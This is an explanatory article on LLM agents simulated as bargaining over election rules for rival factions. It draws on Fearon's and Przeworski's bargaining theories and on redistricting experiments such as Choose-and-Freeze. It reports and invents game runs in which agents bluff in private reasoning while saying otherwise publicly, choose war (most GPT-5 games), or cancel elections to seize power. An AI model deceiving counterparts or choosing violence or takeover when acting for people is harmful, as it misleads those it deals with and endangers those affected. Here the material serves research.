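# LLM agents bargaining over election rules for opposed political factions: what simulated games show about escalation, civil war and authoritarian takeover

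## What is being simulated, and how such a game works

Two hostile groups must agree on the rules of their next election, and an AI agent bargains for each. Researchers use games to study this situation, or more often part of it. They assign the groups' roles to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, let the models exchange messages and offers for several rounds, and record how each game ends. Some games can end only in agreement, while in others the agents can also go to war or one side can seize power permanently.

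An LLM on its own produces text in reply to text. It becomes an LLM agent when a researcher gives it a role, a memory of events and a set of moves, and lets it act over several steps. An agent's principal is the person or group it acts for. A faction is a group of people whose shared political aims conflict with those of another group. A representative agent is an agent instructed to bargain for a faction or a person.

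Principals can be real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became written instructions for each employee's agent. The agents then haggled in a chat channel and closed 186 deals over real goods, including a snowboard, without going back to the employees for approval. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account of a Stanford class by its teacher with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a political version. Thirty students each taught an agent their views, and the agents traded votes in a mock legislature while the students watched but could not intervene.

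In other political games, the principal is only described to the agent. In *Agentmandering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a "Republican" and a "Democratic" agent bargained over electoral district boundaries. Each received a political profile of the state and an instruction to maximise its party's advantage. No real Republicans or Democrats instructed the agents or were affected by the resulting map.

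### One round, step by step

Nobody has run the following example game, and its numbers are made up. A country has a parliament of ten seats. The Coast faction has 55 percent of the voters, most of them in cities. The Inland faction has 45 percent, but it holds six seats and controls the government and the board that certifies elections. The election is twelve weeks away, and each round stands for one week.

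The round opens with a briefing that tells each model whom it represents and what it may do. Coast's briefing describes a majority that is shut out of government and wants a neutral board and seats in proportion to votes. Inland's describes a people who fear permanent rule by the cities. Both briefings list the same moves: propose rules, sign, refuse, call protests, alert the police or militia, attack.

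Each agent then writes a private text and a public one. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, uses this split in a small game where agents choose between attack and restraint. Every reply has separate fields for the action, a message and the reasoning, and in the next period the program returns the reasoning only to the agent that wrote it. In the invented game, Inland's agent writes privately that it could accept proportional seats as long as it keeps the board, but publicly defends the present districts as fair. A researcher who has both texts can detect the bluff, though Chupilkin warns against treating such logs as direct access to a mind, since they are explanations that a model generates on instruction.

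Coast's agent offers proportional seats and a board with equal numbers from each side. Inland's agent counters with proportional seats and the current board. With only two parties a majority vote would be pointless, so a text takes effect when both sign it. Games with more agents use votes. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents draft legal rules, argue for them and vote, with points as the incentive. The designer also chooses whether agreements are binding. In the Stanford class, once an agent had sold its vote, the software cast that vote whatever the agent wrote afterwards. In the invented game signatures are not binding, which is closer to the position of two armed factions with no court to enforce their agreements.

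This week neither agent signs. Coast's agent calls protests in the capital, and Inland's secretly puts the police on alert. The game master decides what follows from these moves. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which one person runs the world and the others play characters in it. A game master can be a human umpire, a fixed program or another LLM. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia, a software library for such games. Its users can let the game master's LLM invent freely, restrict it with hard-coded limits, or choose something in between. In the invented game, the game master rules that the crowds are large, nobody dies, and news of the police alert does not get out.

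The ruling changes the state of the world, and the next round starts from that state. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced the first version of Concordia, in which the game master writes an event statement in response to every action. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) follows the same design. Its game master also keeps track of quantities such as inventories or votes, and players get no report of events they did not observe. In the invented game, round two therefore begins with unrest one step higher, eleven weeks remaining, and the police alert in only Inland's memory. A run is one complete play, from the first briefing to the ending.

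### Why election rules are not ordinary policy

If Coast loses a vote on the fuel tax, it can campaign against the tax and repeal it after the next election. Losing the vote on the district map makes that election harder to win, and the parliament elected then will draw the next map. Election rules determine who makes later decisions, so a loss can compound. A concession on them may also let the other side take back whatever it offered in return, which is one reason two rational sides may fight even though a deal would leave both better off.

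District lines are the best-known example. In a winner-take-all system, where each district elects one member, a mapmaker can pack the other side's voters into a few districts or crack them across many in which they fall just short. If Inland drew ten districts of equal size, it could pack Coast's supporters so that they made up 85 percent of four districts and 35 percent of the other six. Coast would then win 55 percent of the vote but only four seats. With the same voters spread evenly, Coast would win all ten.

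A new electoral map improves a party's odds of winning seats but does not guarantee them. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, reported that at least nine states changed their congressional maps before the American midterm elections of 2026, mostly to help Republicans. California's Democrats redrew theirs in direct response to Texas. Forecasters rated nine of the seats that Republicans had redrawn for themselves as toss-ups or as leaning towards the Democrats, and the Republicans lost all nine. A better test is to compare the result with what the party would have won without the new maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, made that comparison and concluded that the party came out ahead, though North Carolina's map may have hurt it. A game briefing that promises an agent a fixed number of seats for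 a new map therefore offers a guarantee that no real party can get.

Allocating seats proportionally removes much of the mapmaker's power. The D'Hondt method awards seats one at a time. For each seat, it divides each party's vote total by one more than the number of seats the party already has, and the party with the largest result wins the seat. With ten seats and a 55–45 vote, Coast gets six. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of elections and parliaments, measures distortion with the Gallagher index, which is the square root of half the sum of the squared gaps between each party's percentage of votes and its percentage of seats. Zero means perfect proportionality. With identical votes, the packed map scores 15, the even map 45 and the proportional system 5.

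Certification, the official confirmation of the count, comes after the voting. After the 2026 midterms, Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the results (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Their refusal made no difference, since the secretary of state had already certified the statewide result. American state laws generally leave officials little room to refuse. *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (Karalunas, 2024) describes their legal duty to certify and the safeguards against a refusal. A game that lets agents refuse to certify but leaves out those safeguards gives them much more power than the Colorado officials had.

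### How a game codes its endings

A newspaper can call a situation "close to civil war". A game has to assign each run to one ending, so somebody must write down a test for each. These would do for the invented game:

| Ending | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both agents sign the same full set of election rules | Whether either side obeys them on election day |
| Deadlock | Twelve rounds pass and no other test is met | Which rules then apply; if the old ones do, Inland has won |
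| Civil war | Armed units of both sides fight in two rounds running | One-sided killing, which does not count |
| Authoritarian takeover | One side holds power and elections can no longer remove it | Who judges that, if elections still take place |

One game can meet more than one test. If Inland wins a civil war and abolishes elections, a program that stops at the first match records a civil war, while one that checks only the final state records a takeover. Coast's agent might also sign a text that makes Inland's board permanent and unaccountable, which would be both an agreement and a takeover. The designer has to decide how to classify such cases before the first run, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the more interesting result.

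Chupilkin's game shows how much the rate of war depends on how war is defined. Its agents can attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game and counts as war. By that rule, 52 of the 80 games in the basic version (65 percent) ended in war. In 25 of those 52, only one agent attacked, so a rule that required both to attack would have counted 27 wars (34 percent). We can't know what the attacked agents would have done next, because the game stops there. All but one of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything. The prompt matters as much as the definition of war. Every game had a maximum of ten periods, but the agents in the basic version did not know this. When Chupilkin told them, all 80 games ended in war.

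At the other extreme are games in which violence cannot occur. Li and colleagues' agents take turns. One chooses a map from a set of candidates, the other permanently fixes one of its districts, and the process repeats on the remaining territory until the map is complete. Neither agent can walk out. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024), party agents can support, oppose, refine or compromise, for at most three rounds per policy statement. Peaceful results from such games are not evidence that the agents are peaceful. Other games give agents more options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier crisis game whose agents picked from 27 preset options, from negotiation up to starting a conflict. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) has no preset options. Two leaders each state a plan without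 knowing the other's, and an umpire rules on the result. The leaders' briefings steer their choices, and the "hawk" version of one leader has the goal of preserving his country's sovereignty "even if it requires starting a war".

Some design choices are easy to overlook. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), the agents debate and vote on the clauses of a constitution, and they act in alphabetical order of their file names. In the Stanford class, the number of proposals, the supply of tokens for buying votes and the enforcement of deals in code all affected what happened, and the teacher admits not knowing which mattered most.

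Each existing game also covers only part of the situation. Li and colleagues' game has rival parties and real election rules, but its talks cannot fail. Chupilkin's game includes war, but has no factions and nothing to bargain over. In the Stanford class, agents acted for real principals and voted on shareholder proposals.

### Three purposes

Suppose Inland's agent cancels the election in 9 of 30 runs. That result is evidence of different things depending on why someone built the game. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe three motives: the Simulationist wants a faithful model of the real world, the Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems, and the Dramatist wants a good story. They argue that the same software can serve all three, though no single scenario can serve them equally well.

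If the purpose is to predict human politics, the nine cancelled elections are a forecast and should be checked against what people do. Onami and colleagues compare simulated elections in seven countries with the real results. Their simulated voters receive the vote shares of the previous election, so the model should have to beat a forecast that repeats the last result. Bargaining under the threat of civil war is far harder to check because real cases are few and differ in many ways at once.

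If the purpose is to test AI agents, researchers study the agents' own behavior, which need not resemble anyone else's. They change one element and hold the rest fixed. Across the same four versions of Chupilkin's game, 96.3 percent of the games that OpenAI's GPT-5 played ended in war, against 32.5 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet. In Project Deal, the stronger of two Claude models got on average $2.68 more than the weaker one for the same item. These findings hold for particular models under particular instructions, and they go out of date as quickly as the models do. Chupilkin, whose aim lies between prediction and testing, asks whether mechanisms from theories of war appear among LLM agents at all, and explicitly warns against reading the results as evidence about real states.

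Exploring possible scenarios is the loosest of the three purposes, and it overlaps with the Dramatist's. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) gives its agents traumas, hidden agendas and trigger phrases such as "emergency powers" that can make them lose composure. Because these features encourage crises, the runs are a poor guide to how often crises happen. They can, however, produce a coherent sequence of moves that nobody had thought of. If Inland's agent postpones the vote for a recount and then never sets a new date, the designer has found a loophole in the draft rules from a single run.

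## What bargaining theory predicts about election rules and civil war

A civil war would badly hurt both Coast and Inland, and at the end of it one of them would govern the country anyway. They could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that most explanations of war give reasons why a leader might think war worth the losses, but don't explain what keeps the two sides from a settlement both would prefer. Fearon writes about states, which have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Two armed factions in one country are in much the same position if no court or army can enforce agreements between them.

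### Why a deal should exist

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so on average it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both players therefore do better than war under any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would make A lose a share *a* of whatever is at stake and B a share *b*. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share of the stake lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, the combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Unequal strength shifts the range without closing it. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning in the $100 example, war would be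 worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so A would get between $60 and $100 in a deal. B would get at most $40, but would do no worse than by fighting.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about what it is, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the stake is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars. Two princes cannot share a throne, but one can pay the other off, or they can take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. If nobody proposes such a solution, he suspects that the obstacle is domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize. A presidency cannot be divided either, but it can change hands every few years.

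### Bluffing

The first of Fearon's two main explanations for war is private information, meaning facts about a side's strength or willingness to fight that only that side knows. Private information can cause war because each side gains by exaggerating. Without that incentive, the sides could tell each other the facts.

A made-up example shows how this leads to war. A and B again divide $100, with even odds if they fight. War would cost A $10. A doesn't know whether it would cost B $10 or $40, and thinks both equally likely. If A demands $60, B accepts in either case. If A demands $90, B accepts only when war would cost it $40. Otherwise they fight, and fighting is worth $40 to A. Demanding $90 therefore brings A $65 on average, $5 more than demanding $60. A rational A demands $90, which leads to war half the time. Fearon proves more generally that if A's own costs are low enough, its best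 demand always carries some risk of war.

A cannot learn what war would cost B by asking. If the cost is $40, B has an incentive to say $10, because A would then demand only $60, and A knows this. Fearon shows that when messages do not themselves affect either side's payoff, and A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning made little impression.

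A side can show that it isn't bluffing by doing something dangerous that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its troops. The signal is convincing because it is dangerous, so it can also make war more likely. In the invented game, Coast's mass protests could serve as such a signal, but Inland's police alert could not because Inland kept it secret.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Fearon illustrates the simplest kind with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not make them safer, because a dead man cannot retaliate. If striking first raises a side's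 chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war, no peaceful division is stable. Fearon thinks the advantage is seldom that large, and that it more often narrows the bargaining range and makes bluffing more dangerous.

Shifts in power cause trouble more often, and they matter more for election rules. Suppose controlling the government is worth 1 per term, and each later term counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Inland governs now and would win a civil war with 60 percent probability, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 2, win or lose. Fighting today is worth 4 to Inland. Coast proposes new election rules, under which it would soon run the government and the police. Inland's chance of winning a later war would then drop to 30 percent. Coast promises to be generous, but once it is strong it has no reason to leave Inland more than the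 minimum that keeps Inland from fighting. In Fearon's model that minimum is a tenth of the stake per term. Even if Coast gives up everything this term, the deal is worth only 1.9 to Inland, so Inland attacks. It would also attack if its chance of winning a later war fell to anything below about 53 percent.

In this example, Inland fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects Coast to attack. Inland already understands Coast, so better communication would not help. Only a guarantee, or some way for Coast to give up part of its new strength, would help.

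The third commitment problem arises when the sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides wanted to avoid. Election rules resemble those islands, since a concession on them strengthens the other side for the next negotiation. Fearon argues, however, that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a jump in relative strength. Otherwise the sides can trade small concessions that keep their relative strength balanced. By that reasoning, district lines should be easier to settle than certification, because a map can shift one seat at a time, while a single appointment can flip the majority on a five-member board.

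### When a loser accepts defeat

Most election losers accept defeat, which also needs explaining. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) starts with an extreme case in which a coin toss decides who governs. Nobody could feel a duty to respect a coin toss, and it cannot reward good government, yet both sides may still obey it. The loser would do better in the short run by rebelling, but may do better in the long run by waiting for the next toss. The winner would like to cancel the next toss, but that might provoke a revolt. If both sides expect to do better by obeying the rules than by breaking them, the rules are self-enforcing. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes Przeworski as saying that "all the losers want to do is to try again" in a country that has reached this point.

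Coast has just lost an election. Power is again worth 1 per term, and the discount factor is 0.9, so next term counts for 90 percent as much as this one, the term after that for 81 percent, and so on. Coast wins each later election with probability *p*. If it accepts defeat, it gets nothing this term and on average *p* × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) afterwards, which equals 0.9*p*/0.1, or 9*p*.

If Coast fights instead, it has a half chance of winning permanent power, worth 10, and otherwise gets nothing. War reduces its payoff by 2 either way, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Accepting is worth 4.5 when *p* = 0.5, so Coast waits, but only 2.7 when *p* = 0.3, so Coast fights. It prefers to fight whenever *p* is below 1/3. Coast is equally aggressive and has the same army in both cases. Only its electoral prospects differ, and those depend on the election rules.

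| War's chance of success and cost | Value of fighting | Coast accepts defeat if its chance in later elections is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, cost 2 (the example) | 3 | 33% |
| 50%, cost 4 | 1 | 11% |
| 50%, cost 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 60%, cost 2 | 4 | 44% |
| 70%, cost 2 | 5 | 56% |

In the last row even a perfectly fair election, with *p* = 0.5, does not keep the peace.

Patience makes a faction more willing to fight in this example. Even if elections lengthen people's time horizons, as Przeworski's later chapter *How Democracy Works* (2019) argues, that may not make factions more peaceful. The threshold rises to 42 percent with a discount factor of 0.95 and falls to 12.5 percent with 0.8, because Coast would bear the war's losses only once but enjoy the prize forever. If the war instead made the country permanently poorer, patience would no longer favour fighting.

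### The winner's temptation

The winner also has to choose whether to hold another fair election. Astral Codex Ten's *Defining Defending Democracy* points out that the next election is prepared and held while the last winner is still in office. If Inland has won and holds another fair election, it gets 1 for the current term and 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 from later ones, for a total of 5.5. Suppose a takeover has a 70 percent chance of success and lowers Inland's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds. Its expected payoff is then 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so Inland cancels the election, even though Coast was ready to accept defeat.

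A small change in the numbers reverses this result. If a takeover succeeds only 60 percent of the time, or if its cost rises to 2, it is worth 5 and Inland holds the election. The break-even points are a success rate of 65 percent or a cost of 1.5. Choosing a success rate of 70 rather than 60 percent for a simulated game therefore largely determines how it ends, at least for players who calculate.

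Resistance from the other side is the main reason a takeover might fail or hurt the faction attempting it. Once Inland has abolished elections, Coast gains nothing by waiting, so even a poor chance in a fight looks better. If Coast has a 30 percent chance of success and loses 2 by fighting, fighting back is still worth 1. Przeworski argues that the threat of resistance leads winners to keep holding elections and to take less than they could while in office.

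Limiting what a winner may take gives the loser more reason to accept defeat. If a constitution reserves a fifth of the benefits of power for the opposition, accepting defeat is worth 2 + 5.4*p*, and the threshold drops from 33 percent to about 19. The limit also makes a takeover slightly more tempting to Inland, because a fair election is now worth only 5.3 to it. Przeworski's data fit the idea that lopsided power is dangerous, since democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats. But income mattered far more. When he wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, perhaps because people in rich countries have more to lose by fighting.

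### Stable rules and fair rules

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns an earlier version of Przeworski's argument into a formula. Each party compares its chance of winning an election with its chance of winning a war, reduced by the share of wealth the war would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth. If the parties are equally strong in arms, each must win between 40 and 60 percent of elections, or one of them will prefer to fight. If Inland commands the army and would win a war with 80 percent probability, it must win between 64 and 84 percent of elections. Peace would then require elections that favour Inland, because it would prefer war to an even contest.

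Przeworski regards a vote as a rough count of who would fight on each side, so the losers learn that they would probably lose a war too. He concedes that this works less well once armies are professional and strength no longer depends on numbers. Coast has 55 percent of the voters but almost no militia, so its vote share is a poor guide to how it would do in a war.

Fearon's main criticism is that the argument gives no reason to use elections. A coin toss could do the same job, and a designer could weight the coin to match each side's odds of winning a war. If the benefits of power are divisible, two cautious parties would do better by sharing them every year. Przeworski replies that no contract can cover every future decision. Whoever controls the remaining decisions could use them to weaken the other side, so control has to rotate.

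Fearon finds this unconvincing and offers a different explanation. Citizens can remove a ruler only if enough of them revolt together. Each sees how the ruler treats them but not how the ruler treats everyone else, so nobody knows whether others are ready to act. A fixed election date solves this because everyone sees at once if the day passes without a vote. It works less well against gradual fraud, in which a ruler bans one candidate, buys one television station and packs one commission, because no single step is a clear enough signal to revolt. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Professor Przeworski* reports that Przeworski is less worried. He accepts that incumbents may hollow out democracy without abolishing elections, but cites Poland and Brazil as places where voters reversed the process.

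Both explanations can be right, and they apply to different games. When a single agent bargains for each of two factions, no crowd has to coordinate, so Przeworski's calculation covers most of what matters. Fearon's coordination problem appears once a game includes many citizens or several opposition groups.

### Why parties count seats

Since *p* depends on the rules, parties that bargain over rules are bargaining over *p*. In practice they judge rules by the seats they expect to win. Benoit theorises in *Models of electoral system change* (2004) that electoral laws change when every party in some coalition expects more seats under the alternative and the coalition has the power to adopt it. Wikisum's *Boix*, from an archive of graduate students' reading notes, quotes a similar conclusion, that ruling parties in the developed democracies chose systems to maximise their own representation.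 Colomer goes further in *It's Parties that Choose Electoral Systems (Or, Duverger's Laws Upside Down)* (2005). He uses 219 elections in 87 countries to test whether existing parties pick the system that preserves them, the reverse of the textbook claim that the electoral system determines how many parties a country has.

By this logic, the talks between Coast and Inland should end without a deal. Inland has six seats under the packed map and would have four under proportional representation, so it refuses to switch. Coast cannot change the law without Inland's agreement. Only something other than seats, such as a payment, a guarantee or the threat of unrest, can change Inland's position.

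Yet parties often don't make rule changes that would benefit them. They may distrust their own forecasts, and the nine redrawn seats that Republicans lost in 2026 suggest that this distrust is reasonable. Individual members may also refuse to give up safe districts to help the party. The University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power* describes work by Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, who emphasise the fear of revenge. A party that tilts the rules invites its opponent to do the same after the next change of power. They warn that this deterrent can fail. It failed in 2025 and 2026, when Texas redrew its map and California responded by redrawing its own.

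Uncertainty about future strength makes fair rules easier to accept. In a system with ten evenly mixed single-seat districts, a faction with 55 percent of the vote wins every seat, while under proportional representation it wins six. A faction that is sure of its majority therefore wants the district system, and one that is sure of being the minority wants proportional representation. A faction that thinks it equally likely to have 55 or 45 percent expects five seats on average from either system, but districts would give it ten or none, and proportional representation six or four. If both factions are this unsure and dislike risk, both will choose proportional representation.

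Wikisum's notes on Przeworski's 1991 book *Democracy and the Market* apply this to countries that are writing new constitutions. If everyone knows one side is stronger, it imposes rules that favour it. If everyone knows the sides are evenly matched and opposed, civil war becomes a risk. If nobody knows the balance, all sides want checks on whoever wins. But sides can also reach agreement when the balance is known. In South Africa, everybody expected the black majority to win a free election, and the ruling National Party still settled, after bargaining hard for a constitution that would dilute majority rule. In a simulated game, telling each agent its faction's exact vote share removes the uncertainty that makes fair rules attractive.

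### Partisans who will meet again

American election administration is a test of whether repeated play can replace a neutral referee. Issacharoff (2026) notes in *Partisans, Repeat Games, and the Fragility of Self-Governed Elections* that 33 of the 50 states put a partisan officeholder in charge of elections, which almost no other mature democracy does. Missouri's secretary of state showed the danger in 2026 when he dragged out his review of a congressional map that favoured his party, then announced an hour before the deadline that voters could not have a referendum on it. The state's supreme court eventually ordered the use of the earlier map.

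Issacharoff nevertheless judges that the system has generally been good enough to muddle through, and he points to the local level, where the parties share the work of running elections. Forty-two states require polling places to have workers from opposing parties, and in North Carolina every county elections board has two members from each party. These workers and board members can watch each other, and because they will probably count votes together again, a party that cheats this year can expect trouble next time.

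The same logic predicts opportunism when a party thinks only one term ahead. Arizona's legislature took authority over election lawsuits away from a Democratic secretary of state and gave it to the attorney general, but only until the next election for attorney general. Issacharoff calls this "naked, short-term calculation". In Missouri, courts also helped restrain opportunism, so the American record cannot show that repeated play would be enough by itself for Coast and Inland, which have no court that both would obey.

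### Objections

These calculations treat each faction as a single person, but real leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while others bear the costs. If Coast's leader bears only a quarter of the cost, fighting is worth 4.5 to that leader, the same as accepting defeat with even odds in later elections. Fearon leaves such cases out of his 1995 article but calls them very important. The same method can handle them by using the leader's costs instead of the faction's. An LLM agent is an extreme case because it bears no cost of war. Any weight it gives to deaths comes from its training and its briefing.

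Identity is harder to fit into bargaining theory. Part of its effect is to raise the stakes. Suppose Coast's supporters find rule by Inland so humiliating that each term of it counts as a loss of 0.5. Coast then needs a 41 percent chance in later elections instead of 33, so peace is harder but still possible. But some groups reject any compromise. *How Democracy Works* describes Chile before its coup, where the government insisted on nationalising some large firms all at once and the opposition would accept only one firm at a time, with no position in between. The chapter also acknowledges that every society has fanatics who ignore consequences. Fearon could reply that side payments can often create a range of deals both sides would accept. If a group will not trade on any terms, though, bargaining theory can do little more than predict a fight.

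Fearon argues that fear alone doesn't explain a war in which one side arms, the other panics, and somebody shoots. In his view, a complete explanation must also show why the two sides could not negotiate a way out, and it will always be an instance of one of his two mechanisms. This argument works well when the fear has a basis, like Inland's fear of the peace it would get later, but less well for plain panic.

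Fearon concedes that when both sides expect to win, there may be no deal that satisfies them both. If Coast wrongly believes that it would win 70 percent of the time, it values fighting at 5 and goes to war even if the coming elections would be fair. Fully rational leaders would treat an opponent's confidence as evidence and lower their estimate of their own chances. Fearon says he knows of no clear case of leaders doing this in a crisis, which suggests that ordinary overconfidence matters more than military secrets.

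In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, bargaining theory can identify which conditions make war more frequent, but it can't predict whether a given game will end in war.

### Predictions for a game

Game designers can vary the conditions that matter here one at a time, which nobody can do with real countries.

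When players know which round is the last, they have no reason to keep their promises in it, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Expecting this, they have no reason to keep their promises in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. Chupilkin's agents moved in that direction, always going to war once they knew the game was limited to ten periods. But an end date also reduces the value of winning power. If the worked example lasts only five terms, winning power for the rest of the game is worth about 4.1, and fighting is worth only 0.05 to the loser. Players would still benefit from cheating that does them little harm, such as refusing to certify the final election. An announced end date should therefore increase cheating in the last rounds first. It should increase war only where attacking does the attacker little harm, or where the players expect so much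 cheating that waiting is worth nothing.

Messages that carry no penalty for lying should not reduce war in a game where each side hides how much war would hurt it. They should help when the players want the same outcome and only need to coordinate. A way to verify what the other side says should also help. If LLM agents in a game with this hidden information fight less once they can chat, they are being more honest or more trusting than the players in Fearon's model would be. A designer could tell which by giving one side a reason to lie and checking whether it does.

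If the software carries out whatever both sides sign, wars caused by broken promises should disappear, while wars caused by bluffing should remain. Revealing how much each side would really lose in a war should prevent the wars caused by bluffing but not those caused by broken promises. Running the game with neither change, each change alone, and both together could separate the two mechanisms. If the war rate stayed high with both changes, neither of Fearon's explanations would account for it.

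A single opponent can easily threaten to resist a takeover, but this is difficult for ten opponents who cannot see what the others know. Fearon's 2006 model implies that takeovers should become more common as the opposition splits into more agents with private information, and that a public election date should reverse much of that effect. An agent that cancels the vote should meet more resistance than one that changes the rules slightly in its own favor each round.

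## Experiments in which agents bargain over election rules and government

No published experiment appears to test these predictions in a single game. Such a game would need agents to bargain over election rules for opposed factions, in several rounds, with civil war or a takeover among the possible endings. Existing studies, including those of Li and colleagues and Chupilkin, each have only some of these features. In other studies, agents negotiate a government's programme, vote on laws or write rules for themselves, but those games cannot end in civil war or a takeover. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, the experimenters set the voting system and the agents cannot renegotiate it.

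Simulations can also estimate the effects of election rules. In a simulation by Onami and colleagues, single-seat districts tended to leave two serious candidates, as political scientists expect. A faction could use such a forecast to decide which rules to demand, but no faction in that simulation bargains over the electoral system. The bargaining experiments show much more about what kind of deal agents reach than about whether they reach one.

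### Choose and freeze on nine towns

Li and colleagues took their procedure, Choose-and-Freeze, from Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, who devised it in 2017 for human parties. It extends the old way of sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other picks. One party chooses a map, the other freezes one of its districts, and they swap roles for the remaining territory.

A made-up country of nine towns illustrates this. Each town has the same number of voters and votes as a block. Five towns vote for Coast and four for Inland. The map must divide the towns into three connected districts of three towns each, and a faction wins a district's seat if it has two or more of the towns.

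| West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Coast | 2 Coast | 3 Inland |
| 4 Coast | 5 Coast | 6 Inland |
| 7 Coast | 8 Inland | 9 Inland |

Suppose Inland chooses first and picks the districts 1-2-4, 3-5-6 and 7-8-9. Coast wins all three towns in the first district but loses each of the others by two towns to one, so Inland, the minority, would get two of the three seats. Coast responds by freezing 7-8-9, a district it loses. Coast then divides the other six towns into 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and wins both. Inland freezes one of these, which leaves the other as the last district, and Coast ends up with two seats.

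Coast had to look ahead to get that result. If it had frozen 3-5-6 instead, the remaining towns would have formed a chain that could be legally divided in only one way, and Inland would have kept two seats. Coast can also lose a seat by choosing badly when it goes first. If it picks the three columns of the table, it would win two seats if the map stayed unchanged. However, Inland can freeze 1-4-7, where Coast holds all three towns, then redraw the rest as 2-3-6 and 5-8-9 and win both. If Coast opens with 1-2-3, 4-7-8 and 5-6-9, it gets two seats whatever Inland does. On this map, careful players therefore reach the same result whoever starts.

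In each round of Li and colleagues' game, a program generates 100 legal maps of the remaining territory, and the choosing agent picks one. The agents make no offers, threats or promises, so they bargain only in the sense that each can anticipate the other's next move. In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played both parties ten times in each state, with vote data from the 2020 presidential election.

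### Fairer maps, by which measure?

Li and colleagues conclude that their method significantly reduces partisan bias and unfairness. They define bias as the Democratic margin of victory or defeat averaged over all districts, so zero is best and a positive number means an advantage for Democrats. Unfairness is the share of residents whose party lost in their district. The table compares the negotiated maps with the maps in force and with maps from ReCom, the random generator that supplied the agents' options.

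| State | Bias in points: in force | Bias: random | Bias: negotiated | Unfairness: in force | Unfairness: random | Unfairness: negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 3.05 | 2.68 | 3.41 | 42.4% | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| Georgia | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 35.6% | 36.7% | 34.9% |
| Michigan | −2.06 | −2.30 | −2.40 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 39.6% |
| North Carolina | −2.07 | −2.32 | −2.22 | 41.5% | 41.9% | 39.4% |
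| Nevada | 3.17 | 4.87 | 4.57 | 42.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 36.1% | 36.6% | 34.8% |
| Wisconsin | 0.81 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 39.6% | 42.1% | 39.3% |

In six of the seven states, the negotiated maps scored worse on bias than the maps in force. They also scored worse on bias than the random maps in Arizona and Michigan. They scored better on unfairness than the random maps in every state, and better than the maps in force in every state except Nevada, where the two were about equal.

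The bigger problem is that neither measure takes seats into account. In the nine-town country, Coast's average share of the vote across districts is five ninths on every possible map, so its bias score is 11 points whether it wins one seat or two. In a real state the score would move a little, because turnout differs between districts, but it would still barely reflect gerrymandering. The unfairness measure can even rate a less fair map as fairer. Inland's opening map, which gives the minority two seats, leaves two of the nine towns on the losing side of their district (22 percent), while the final map, on which the majority wins, leaves three (33 percent). Packed districts contain few losers, so a lower score may only reflect safer seats. The Gallagher index, which compares seats with votes, would have been a better test.

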